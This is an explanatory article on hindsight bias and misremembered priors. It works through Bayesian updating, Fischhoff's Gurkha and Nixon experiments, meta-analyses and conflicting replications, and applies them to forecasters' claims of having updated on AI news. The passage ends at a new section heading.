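# Hindsight bias and misremembered priors in reports of changed beliefs

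## What does it mean to update on evidence, and to misremember where you started?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to judge that it was more foreseeable than it was, or to remember having thought it more likely than they did. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began studying it experimentally in the early 1970s. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis, court cases, elections and sport.

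The bias matters for anyone who describes a change of mind. Someone who says "That result took me from 10% to 40%" is making two claims, one about what they think now and one about what they thought earlier. The second relies on memory, and they already know the result when they try to remember. Forecasters who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often talk like this when a company releases a model or publishes a safety experiment, and readers may well judge how much the news should count by the size of the stated change.

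### Priors, posteriors and updates

A person's prior is the probability they gave to a claim before the evidence in question arrived. Their posterior is the probability they give after it. To update is to move from one to the other, and the rule for how far to move is easiest to write in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

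posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of becoming law, and on Tuesday the chair of its committee endorses it. If chairs endorse 80% of the bills that become law and 20% of those that fail, an endorsement is four times as likely for a bill that will pass as for one that will fail, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 4 gives posterior odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. Counting bills gives the same answer. Of 100 such bills, 20 pass and 80 fail. Chairs endorse 16 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so half of the endorsed bills pass.

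On Friday someone asks the forecaster how the endorsement changed their opinion. The forecaster sincerely says, "I was at about 35%, and it took me to 50%." That 35% is a remembered prior, the probability a person later says they gave before the evidence. The 15 points are a reported update, the person's own account of how far the evidence moved them. The recorded update is the difference between dated forecasts on the same question made before and after the evidence, here 30 points. Measuring it requires timestamped forecasts, which are stored with their dates so that their author cannot later alter them undetected. The forecaster weighed the evidence correctly and holds the correct posterior, but misremembers the prior.

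A weakness of recorded updates is that they reflect everything that happened between the two forecasts, not only the evidence in question. The closer in time the forecasts are to the evidence, before and after, the better.

### Learning from an outcome is not the error

A probability can rise after the fact without bias. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) illustrates this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball four times, noting its colour and putting it back each time, and gets two red and two blue. The probability that the fifth ball will be blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the probability of drawing blue from this urn should then be more than 50%, because the fifth draw is evidence about what the urn contains.

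The size of the increase depends on what one assumed about the urn before the first draw, which Fischhoff and Beyth left open. If every proportion of blue was equally likely at that point, the probability that the next draw is blue is the number of blues so far plus one, divided by the number of draws so far plus two. That gives 3/6 before the fifth draw and 4/7, about 57%, after it.

Given everything we now know, the probability of drawing blue from this urn is about 57%. Before the fifth draw you gave blue a probability of 50%, and no later draw can change that. The difference is what you learned from that draw. Someone who says they gave blue 57% before the fifth draw misstates their own earlier belief, and their account implies that they learned nothing from the fifth ball.

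Outside the laboratory, it is easy to confuse updating on evidence with misremembering where you started. Roese and Vohs observe that experienced decision makers often resist the idea of hindsight bias because it sounds like a criticism of learning from experience. They respond by asking what the new knowledge will be used for. Their example is a tumour that is visible on a later X-ray but not on an early one. A doctor treating the patient today should use the later image, but a court deciding whether the first doctor was careless should not, because the first doctor did not have it.

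Anyone can calculate how far a probability should rise after a draw from an urn, but nobody can do this for a one-off event such as a president's trip abroad, because there is no agreed model of how such events come about. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that in real life much of the rise just makes the past look less surprising than it was, but they could not prove this for any single event. They could check whether people misreport their own earlier forecasts, because those forecasts were written down. The same reasoning applies to claims of having updated. People may dispute for years whether a forecaster was right to move 30 points on a piece of news, but a dated forecast can show at once whether the forecaster moved 30 points or 15.

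### Three parts of hindsight bias

In their overview of the field, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe two classic forms of the effect. In one, people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than people who do not, even when they try to ignore what they know. Fischhoff's name for this was creeping determinism, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. In the other, people misremember their own earlier judgments. Researchers have since come to divide hindsight bias into three parts, which Roese and Vohs label with phrases a person might use:

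- memory distortion ("I said it would happen"): the person recalls an earlier judgment as closer to the outcome than it was;
- inevitability ("It had to happen"): the person believes that the circumstances left little room for anything else;
- foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"): the person believes that they saw the outcome coming, or could have.

An example from von der Beck's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *I knew it all along*, shows how three forms of hindsight bias differ. After a car crash on an icy road, one person may overstate how likely they had thought an accident was. Another may feel that the state of the road made an accident unavoidable. A third may say they knew it was too dangerous to drive. A person could hold the second view while remembering their own forecast perfectly.

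Researchers disagree about how closely memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability are linked. Roese and Vohs arrange them as levels, with memory distortion at the bottom and each higher level incorporating the one below, though they call the evidence for this arrangement sparse. Von der Beck denies any such link between memory distortion and inevitability. An experiment in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) fits the view that the links are looser better. In it, 91 people listened to 16 everyday stories, rated how well each would turn out on a scale from 0 to 100 before hearing the ending, and later tried to recall that rating. Before and after hearing the ending, they also rated statements such as "I know how the situation will turn out" (foreseeability) and "Under the given circumstances the outcome of the situation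 is essentially determined" (inevitability). The 45 participants aged 64 or over showed more memory distortion than the 46 aged 30 or under, recalling their expectations as closer to the actual endings. The two age groups did not differ in their impressions of inevitability and foreseeability.

Memory distortion is the part of hindsight bias that matters most for reported updates, because a reported update is the difference between a current belief and a remembered prior. "This was bound to happen" is a claim about the world, and "Anyone could have seen this coming" is a claim about what the available information supported. Neither gives the speaker's starting probability, and either may be true even if the speaker was badly surprised. Ordinary speech blurs these distinctions. "I wasn't surprised by this result" can mean that the result makes sense to the speaker now or that the speaker gave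 it a high probability beforehand, and only the second meaning can be checked against a record.

### The two kinds of experiment

In a memory design, people make a forecast or an estimate, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they first said. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a woman guesses that a standard piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls her guess as 80.

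A single error like this proves little, because people misremember in every direction. Experimenters therefore include control questions, for which participants don't learn the true answer before trying to recall their first one. People remember their first answers to these questions more accurately, and their errors go towards the truth about as often as away from it. Hindsight bias is the systematic shift towards the true answer that appears when people have learned it. Researchers measure how often answers shift separately from how far they shift, because a group could show many small shifts or a few large ones.

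People asked to recall an earlier probability seldom rely on memory alone. In the first study to use the memory design, on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to give again "the same probabilities which you gave then". Students who could not remember were to give the probability they would have given on the eve of the trip. The answers therefore mix memory with reconstruction, and nobody can tell which are which. This matters little here, because a forecaster who says "I was at 10%" may equally be recalling a number or working out what it must have been.

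In a hypothetical design, nobody makes an earlier forecast. People who know the outcome say what they would have forecast without it, and the experimenter compares their answers with those of a separate group who don't know the outcome. In Roese and Vohs's example, two groups watch a football game but only one sees the ending, and that group then estimates the home team's chances as though it hadn't seen the ending. A gap between the groups shows that people find it hard to set aside what they know, but it cannot show that any particular person misremembered a forecast, because nobody had made one.

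Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, made both comparisons in one experiment with 90 participants, mostly students. Each scenario had two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and it either strengthens or weakens. People who did not know the result gave the actual outcome an average probability of 49.8%. People who knew it but tried to answer as if they did not gave it 58.9%, nine points higher. When the first group learned the result and answered again, their average rose 13 points to 62.8%. This second comparison is close to a memory design, but participants were told to disregard the outcome, not to recall their earlier answer.

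Salmen and colleagues also reversed the order, showing people who had first answered with the outcome in front of them the same scenario without it and asking them to try not to use what they knew. Their average fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, about the same as that of the group that had answered without knowing the outcome. Salmen and colleagues conclude that people can set an outcome aside when the task signals that they should, and that part of the usual effect comes from how people interpret the question. Participants may instead have been guessing what a naive answer looked like, because the experimenters had told everyone at the start how judgments made before and after an outcome typically differ. On either reading, a gap between the two kinds of judgment in a hypothetical design may be partly due to how the experimenter asks the question.

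When people who say they have updated once wrote a number down, their situation resembles a memory design, in which participants try to recall forecasts they recorded earlier. Many people never wrote one down. They are more like 64 other students in the Nixon study, who had made no forecasts and had to reconstruct the ones they would have made. Fischhoff and Beyth could compare those answers only with the typical forecasts of students who had taken part beforehand, and found a similar lean towards what had happened. If a commentator left no record, the best anyone can do is make the same kind of comparison with other people's forecasts from the time.

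### Settled questions and open ones

Whether an AI model passes a test is a settled question once someone has run the test. A pass could not have occurred if the claim that the model passes were false, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the posterior is 100% whatever the prior was. The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century is an open question, and evidence on it has a finite likelihood ratio that people can argue about. A model's score settles whether models can pass that test this year, and it is also evidence, strong or very weak, about what later models may do. When people say that a release made them update, they often mean that they updated on an open question.

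Most hindsight experiments concern settled questions. Von der Beck points out that researchers have generally treated knowledge of an outcome as either present or absent. It is unclear whether hindsight bias should be stronger or weaker for open questions. People who know that a question is unresolved are aware of the alternatives, and thinking about alternatives tends to reduce hindsight bias. However, people are unlikely to mistake a present certainty of 100% for last year's forecast, whereas a present estimate of 30% is one they could plausibly have held a year ago.

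Von der Beck tested people's memory of their earlier estimates using Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which vanished with 239 people aboard on 8 March 2014. Within days, 432 people divided 100% among four explanations: a hijacking that ended in a crash, a hijacking that ended in a landing, a technical failure, and deliberate damage. A year later, the plane was still missing and no new information had emerged about what happened on board. This time, 100 of the same people answered again, with 42 giving their current opinion and 58 trying to reproduce their original estimates. Those 58 had originally put technical failure at 21% but remembered putting it at 41%. The 42 who gave their current opinion put it at 50%.

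Participants' opinions had changed, and their memories of their earlier opinions had moved most of the way toward the new ones, although there was no outcome for anyone to know. Von der Beck goes further and says that participants believed they had held their current view all along, because remembered and current estimates did not differ significantly. The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The remembered and current estimates were nine points apart (41% and 50%), answers within each group varied widely, and with groups of 42 and 58, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Fewer than a quarter of the original respondents came back, too. The shift from the original 21% to the remembered 41% is better supported.

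A second experiment, with 94 participants and a fictitious missing ferry, compared the two kinds of question directly. Participants first read material that pointed to a technical failure and, about four days later, material that pointed to overloading. Some learned only that overloading was now the most likely cause, while others learned that searchers had found the ferry and confirmed overloading as the cause. Both groups misremembered their first estimates in the direction of overloading, and von der Beck found no significant difference in the size of the shift. The research on conjectures later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Is There Hindsight Bias Without Real Hindsight?* (von der Beck, Cress and Oeberst, 2019).

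Related evidence can also distort people's memory of their earlier estimates when a true answer exists but they never learn it. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, a conference poster, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) had 292 people estimate the populations of countries and later recall their estimates. Before recalling them, some people saw the correct figures and others saw correct figures for different countries. Both groups remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been. There was no such bias among people who saw the same numbers as the first group but believed they were film budgets, or among people who saw no numbers. Country populations are very different from opinions about the future of AI, and the figures in the experiment were true and undisputed, which evidence on open questions about AI seldom is.

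## What did Fischhoff's experiments find?

The hypothetical and memory designs both go back to studies that Baruch Fischhoff ran with students in Israel in the early 1970s. Bernstein and colleagues credit two of the resulting papers with launching the scientific study of hindsight bias. One is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the 1975 paper), which described three experiments on people who had made no forecasts. The other is Fischhoff and Beyth's Nixon study.

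### The British and the Gurkhas

Each student in the first 1975 experiment read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event. One passage, from a history book, described a war that began in 1814, when the governor-general of India sent troops against the Gurkhas of Nepal to stop their raids on Bengal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited their tactics. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The passage stopped before the end of the war, and students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement and a stalemate with one.

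Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read it with an added sentence stating that one of the endings had happened, a different ending for each group. The British actually won, so three of these four groups read a false ending. Fischhoff chose little-known events so that students would not recognize a false ending. Every group estimated how probable each ending was in light of the information in the passage. These are the average estimates for 100 English-speaking students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 20 to a group.

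| Ending | Average probability, students who read no ending | Average probability, students who read that this ending happened | Second odds divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

Fischhoff used three other passages, one on a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two on patients in psychotherapy. He gave two of the four passages to two different sets of students, which made six versions with four endings each, or 24 comparisons like the rows of the table. The average probability rose in all 24, for false endings as well as true ones, by 3.6 to 23.4 points, with a mean of 10.8. Just over 70% of the students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than the average of those who had not, but only 2.1%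 gave it 100%.

About 370 students took part. Some classes answered questions about two passages, and the four endings of each passage share one comparison group, so the 24 results are not independent. Even so, 24 out of 24 is hard to attribute to chance.

Fischhoff also calculated the effect in odds, treating the average probability from students who had read no ending as the prior and the average from students who had read one as the posterior, and dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. For a British victory, the odds rose from 0.338/0.662, or 0.51, to 0.572/0.428, or 1.34, a ratio of 2.6. Over the 24 endings, this ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. The students were judging how likely an ending had been given the passage, not whether it had happened, but reading that it had happened raised the average estimate about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2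 would. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 25% to 40%, and one of 5% to a little under 10%.

The ratio tended to be higher for endings that had seemed less likely to students who read only the passage. Fischhoff concluded that unlikely outcomes have more impact when people learn of them. That may be right, but the calculation would produce some of this pattern anyway, because the ratio divides by the starting odds. With about 20 people in a group, an average can come out low by chance, which makes the ratio high.

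Reading an ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. They rated the relevance of each of the twelve statements in the Gurkha passage on a seven-point scale. Among Hebrew-speaking students at the University of the Negev, the fact that the officers learned caution late averaged 4.28 for those who read no ending, 5.78 for those who read that the British had won, and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The difficulty of even finding the enemy in the mountains averaged 4.39, 5.72 and 3.72, respectively. Fischhoff compared this with what the historian Roberta Wohlstetter had written about the attack on Pearl Harbor, that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but beforehand is obscure and has several conflicting meanings.

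These results don't prove that the students made a mistake. Nobody had asked them to disregard the ending, and a reader who believes the extra sentence has learned something, as with the fifth ball from the urn. Fischhoff doubted that such learning explained the students' 10.8-point shift, but nobody can tell from a single war how much of the shift was excessive.

### Trying to set the outcome aside

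In his next experiment, Fischhoff gave all four passages, each with an ending, to 80 students in an introductory statistics class at the University of the Negev, and asked them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". Students who could do this should have answered like those who had never read an ending. But the 80 students gave the endings they had read probabilities that were 9.2 points higher on average, and higher in 13 of 16 cases. The instruction reduced the original 10.8-point difference by only 1.6 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

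Their relevance ratings followed the same pattern. Of the 184 ratings Fischhoff compared, 128 had shifted in the same direction as the ratings of students who knew the ending and were free to use it. Someone who had read that the British won, for example, believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without being told the outcome.

Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice that an outcome has changed how they see a situation, or notice and cannot undo the change. The experiment does not show which, and either way someone trying to state an earlier belief gives the same wrong number. Salmen and colleagues later found that people can set an outcome aside when the task makes clear that they should, which suggests that some of the 9.2 points may reflect how students understood the instruction. The comparison is also weaker because the students who had read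 no ending came from the first experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to read no ending or to try to ignore one.

The third experiment did not have that weakness. Fischhoff asked 94 students in an intermediate statistics class to guess how students at other universities had answered, and reminded them before every set of questions that those students did not know the ending. One group read no endings, and their guesses differed from the uninformed students' actual answers by only 3.5 points on average. Students who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that ending, on average, than the group that had read none. So people who knew the result overestimated how well strangers, as well as they themselves, could have foreseen it.

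The Gurkha passage is the best known of the four, but it produced almost no effect when students tried to ignore the ending. Students who had read of a British victory gave that outcome a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had read no ending. The average rise across its four endings was about one point, compared with about eight for the Atlanta passage and thirteen or fourteen for the therapy cases. Fischhoff could find no explanation for the weak effect except sampling error. When students guessed other people's answers, the effect returned, with rises of 13 points for a British victory and 18 for a Gurkha one.

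Yudkowsky (2007) gives a popular account of the Gurkha study in *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but gets some of it wrong. He credits the study to Fischhoff and Beyth's 1975 paper, which is the Nixon paper and does not mention the Gurkhas, as readers worked out in the comments. He also mixes two experiments. He writes that the students had to say what they would have predicted, which was the task in the experiment on ignoring the ending. He then reports that every group gave a higher probability to the ending it had read than any other group did, which matches the table above but not the results of that experiment. There, students who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 21.7%, the lowest figure of all five groups.

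### Recalling forecasts of Nixon's trips

To test memory itself, Fischhoff and Beyth collected real forecasts. On 20 February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, students in two classes at the Hebrew University estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, of fifteen possible outcomes of the trip. Many of them also did this for fifteen possible outcomes of his visit to the Soviet Union, planned for May. In late May, a statistics class at the University of the Negev made forecasts for the Soviet trip. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Chairman Mao at least once, Nixon announcing that the China trip had been a success, the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme, and the arrest of a group of Soviet Jews trying to speak to Nixon.

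Fischhoff and Beyth did not tell the students that there would be a second session. In that session, the students received the same outcomes in a different order, so they could not rely on remembering, say, that their last three answers had all been 0%. The instructions presented the exercise as research on whether good forecasters remember their forecasts well. Fischhoff and Beyth asked the students which events they thought had happened only after collecting the recalled probabilities. The analysis uses these beliefs rather than the historical facts because students often disagreed with one another, and with press reports, about what had taken place, and a person's memory can only drift towards what that person thinks happened.

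Fischhoff and Beyth classed a student as showing the bias if more of the student's remembered probabilities had moved towards the believed outcome than away from it. If memory errors were random, about half of the students would show the bias. For events that students believed had happened, 74% of students showed it.

The proportion was higher after a longer delay, at 67% for students who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% for those who waited longer. Fischhoff and Beyth give the longer delay as three to six months, but by the dates they print, it was nearly four months for one class and nearly eight for a group that answered by post. The evidence for the difference is weak. The test statistic was 1.945, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and 41 people count twice in the 84% because they answered about both trips. The groups also came from different classes, so they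 differed in more than the delay. None of these percentages measures how far anyone's memory moved. A student with four shifts towards the outcome and three away from it counts the same as one with twelve and none.

The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57% of students lowered more of these probabilities than they raised, which is not significantly different from half. A longer delay did not strengthen the bias. The figure was 64% after two weeks and 51% later, or 46% if one adds up the counts in the paper's table. Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this, and offered several explanations after the fact. People may simply pay less attention to things that fail to happen. Nixon's trips were also remarkable for how little they produced, and students may have remembered being surprised by that. In February there had also been some doubt about whether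 the trips would take place, which lowered every forecast. Once the trips were over, students may have forgotten the doubt and recalled their forecasts as higher, whether or not the event had occurred.

Going by the class sizes, 174 students made forecasts. Of these, 93 answered the recall questions in class and 23 by post, so the results cover 116 people, or two-thirds of those who started. Nobody knows whether the other third would have remembered better or worse. Most of the students had chosen courses in statistics, research methods or psychology.

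### What the fitted lines show

Fischhoff and Beyth also looked at how large the shifts were. For each starting probability (0%, 5%, 10% and so on), they took the median remembered probability and fitted a straight line through these medians. They did this separately for the events that students believed had happened and those they believed had not:

happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original

did not happen: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

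Suppose a student originally gave an event a 30% probability. If the student believes the event happened, the first line gives a remembered probability of 54 + 0.37 × 30, or about 65%. If the student believes it did not, the second line gives 7 + 0.63 × 30, or about 26%. The results for other starting probabilities are as follows.

| Original forecast | Remembered, event believed to have happened | Remembered, event believed not to have happened |
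|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 26% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 70% | 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

For events believed to have happened, the remembered probability is higher than the original for every forecast below about 86%. For events not believed to have happened, it is lower for every forecast above about 19%. The pattern reverses at the extremes, partly because a forecast of 0% cannot be remembered as lower and one of 100% cannot be remembered as higher.

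Imperfect memory would flatten a line like this even without hindsight bias. People who have half forgotten a number tend to give a middling one, so they recall very low forecasts as higher and very high ones as lower. This is regression to the mean. It appeared when Fischhoff and Beyth fitted one line to all the events, both those that students believed had happened and those they believed had not. That line was 9.4 + 0.87 × the original forecast, which is close to perfect recall with a slight pull away from the extremes. But simple forgetting doesn't depend on what happened later, so two students who both said 30% and half forgot it should recall about the same number, whether or not they believed the event had happened. The separate lines for the two kinds of event instead give a recalled forecast of 65% for a student who believed it had happened and 26% for one who believed it had not.

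A subtler kind of regression might still separate the lines somewhat. Students had generally given higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Suppose most of a class gave a meeting between Nixon and Mao an 80% chance and one student gave it 30%. If that student later forgot the figure and worked out a sensible forecast afresh, the answer might well be nearer 80%, even if knowing the outcome had no influence. This would raise unusually low forecasts of events that happened, but it should lower unusually high ones about as often, so it does not explain why three-quarters of students moved up more often than down.

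The lines are fitted to group medians, not individual answers, and some of the medians rest on five or fewer judgments. The lines also combine delays of two weeks with delays of many months, and remembered answers with reconstructed ones. A correlation of 0.80 or 0.85 between medians is therefore weak evidence of how closely any one person's memory would follow the line. It would be a mistake to infer from someone's remembered 65% that their original answer was 30%.

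### Surprises that people forget

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated, except that too many of the events they had thought very unlikely happened. Students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, and 16% of those they had given a 5% chance.

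Students remembered hardly any such surprises. They believed that very few of the events they remembered giving less than 30% had happened. The fitted line for events believed to have happened starts at 54%, so someone who gave an event 5% and saw it happen would typically remember a forecast above 50%. Students were better at remembering surprises of the opposite kind. They still remembered giving 90% or more to some events that had not happened, which fits with the weaker bias for non-events.

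Fischhoff and Beyth thought that this could stop people from learning. Surprises can show forecasters where their understanding is poor, so those who forget them have less reason to change anything. In their example, somebody gives an event a 30% chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and remembers having given it 50%. They conclude that they saw it coming but failed to act, and resolve to be ready next time for anything at 50%. The next similar event will again look like 30% in advance and catch them unprepared. Had they remembered the 30%, they might have learned that their information was poor and that they should expect more surprises.

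Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, discussed a real case. That spring the Oregon State Penitentiary had given an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer and model prisoner, and he had absconded. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. On that reading, the episode teaches wardens to deny passes to prisoners who are obviously going to escape, which is useless advice. Fischhoff thought the better lesson was that prisoners' behaviour is hard to predict, so a prison must either accept some escapes or change the pass scheme. More generally, he argued that people test their hypotheses about the world against past events, and if they underestimate how surprising those events were, they subject the hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests".

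This argument goes beyond the data. The experiments measured memory and judgment, and did not give participants a chance to learn from a mistake and forecast again. Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledged that they had not established a causal link. In a footnote they also raised the objection that perhaps learning depends on people now holding the right probabilities, not on remembering the old ones. On this view, someone who wrongly remembers saying 50% but now has an accurate idea of how often such events occur is no worse at forecasting. They replied that learning usually has to be at least partly conscious, and that people's probabilities after the event are generally not accurate anyway. They cited the creeping determinism results for the second claim, although those results cannot show how much of the rise in probability was excessive. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff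 wrote more cautiously that the bias "could, in the extreme" lead from a past without surprises to a future full of them.

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. In a later report, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff wrote that it works better to argue that what happened was not inevitable, though he doubted this was enough. His earliest advice, from 1974, was to keep a written record of one's predictions and the reasons for them. He suggested that people without such a record assume they had known less than they now feel they did, and watch themselves closely for a couple of weeks to find out how much less.

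## How large is the effect, and do experts show it?

The measured size of hindsight bias varies widely between experiments. Even within Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring an ending, the shift was much larger for the therapy cases than for the Gurkha war. Psychologists have published two large meta-analyses of hindsight bias, each of which averages the results of many studies.

### The average across studies

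Studies measure the bias in percentage points, on seven-point scales or in millions of inhabitants, so a meta-analysis needs a common unit. One such unit, d, is the average answer of people who know the outcome minus the average answer of people who don't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers are spread. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points and people who know the outcome answer 10 points higher on average, d is 0.4. Memory designs instead use the difference between remembered and original answers.

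Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

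The older meta-analysis seems at first to have found much less. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported an average r of 0.17. Here r is the correlation between knowing the outcome and the answer a person gives, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.03, so knowing the outcome accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. But r and d measure the same thing in different units. For two groups of equal size,

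d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

so an r of 0.17 is a d of 0.35. The two teams found nearly the same average, although this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they were probably summarizing many of the same experiments.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and suggested that it "may not be as worrisome as commonly assumed". They calculated that it might change the decisions of as few as 0% of people or as many as 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar people were with the task and what they had learned about the outcome. Suppose people must say whether a risk was high enough to call for precautions, and half of those who don't know the outcome say yes. If knowing the outcome raises estimates of the risk by a d of 0.39, about 65% of those who know it will say yes, so the verdict changes for about 15 people in 100. The same shift changes no verdicts if nobody's estimate is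 close to the threshold for calling for precautions.

Two things suggest that the true average is somewhat lower than 0.39. Only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished, and journals have tended to prefer studies that find an effect. Guilbault and colleagues' figure also leaves out comparisons for which they had no effect size. Papers often omit the numbers for results that were not significant, so the missing comparisons probably showed weaker effects than the rest.

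The size of the effect also varies between kinds of study. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects when people gave numerical probabilities than when they used verbal scales, and when outcomes were neutral rather than good or bad. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions (general-knowledge questions with answers in a reference book) than for other material. A forecaster who says "I was at 10%" is giving a number, which should make the bias larger, but the forecast is about a real event, often one the forecaster cares about, which should make the bias smaller. We therefore can't tell from the averages how far this forecaster's memory has moved.

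Guilbault and colleagues also found that effects were no smaller in studies where researchers tried to reduce the bias than in studies where they did not, but were larger where researchers tried to increase it.

An early experiment of Fischhoff's also used almanac questions, and directly compared memory with hypothetical judgment. Richards Heuer, a former intelligence officer, described it in a chapter that the CIA (1999) published. About 320 people answered 75 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Fischhoff then gave one group 25 of the same questions with the correct answers circled, and asked them to repeat their original responses. A second group received 25 new questions, also with the answers marked, and was asked to respond as if they had not seen the answers. Both groups overestimated what they had known or would have known, but the second group did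 so more. In two runs of the experiment, the second group gave the correct answers higher probabilities than they should have on 19 and 20 of the 25 questions.

### Conflicting replications

Many of the studies in both meta-analyses date from before psychologists routinely preregistered their work by publishing their methods and planned analyses before collecting data. Several teams have since repeated the 1975 experiment in which Fischhoff asked students to ignore an ending they had read. An online atlas of replications, kept by the open-research organisation FORRT, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper, one successful and two failed.

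The successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), found an average d of 0.60 among 890 participants, well above the average in either meta-analysis. Chen and colleagues describe it as a very close replication.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who had read an ending and those who had not. In an analysis they call exploratory, they pooled all the comparisons and found a d of 0.12. They concluded that the experiment has low replicability. The confidence interval in their abstract runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which extends five times as far above the estimate as below it, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint. The safest interpretation is that the effect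 is small and could be zero.

The atlas attributes the other failure to Pinto (2024), but the two entries may record the same project. Both describe a replication of Fischhoff's experiment with an added study of depressive symptoms. The atlas quotes Pinto as finding "no significance (p < 0.05) between retrospective and prospective judgments in our sample", and the abstract by Seda and colleagues has the same sentence with "difference" in place of "significance". The 2025 paper does not list Pinto as an author, so the 2024 entry could also be a student's thesis on shared data, or a separate sample written up from the same template. Until this is settled, it is better to count one success and one failure, not two failures.

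The table compares the four averages. The last column uses an assumed standard deviation of 25 points for individual forecasts, chosen only for illustration.

| Source | d | Share of people without the outcome whose answer is below the average answer of people with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 122 studies | 0.35 (from r = 0.17) | 64% | 9 |
| Guilbault and colleagues, 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% | 10 |
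| Chen and colleagues, 890 people | 0.60 | 73% | 15 |
| Seda and colleagues, 431 people | 0.12 | 55% | 3 |

With samples this large, chance alone probably does not explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.12. Cultural differences might, but the evidence is mixed. Bernstein and colleagues cite research that found hindsight bias across cultures, along with two studies that suggest otherwise. The choice of passages might also matter, since the Gurkha war and the therapy cases gave such different results in the original study. The instructions might matter too. If people can set an outcome aside when the task makes clear that they should, as Salmen and colleagues found, small changes in wording or translation could strengthen or weaken the effect.

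The dispute has limited relevance to reports of changed beliefs. Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues both used the hypothetical design, so neither experiment tests whether people misremember a number they once gave. Even if the Brazilian result is right, and people are better than Fischhoff thought at imagining not knowing an outcome, they might still remember their own forecasts poorly.

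Recent work on memory has mostly used general-knowledge questions. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a conceptual replication, a test of the same idea with different methods, of a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur. In the 2023 experiment, as in the conference poster on country populations, people's memories of their estimates shifted towards the truth even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. But estimating a quantity that one could look up differs from giving a probability to something that has not happened yet. Better evidence on memory for such probabilities comes from people who made forecasts about their own lives, their countries or their field of study, and later tried to recall them.

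### Founders whose businesses never opened

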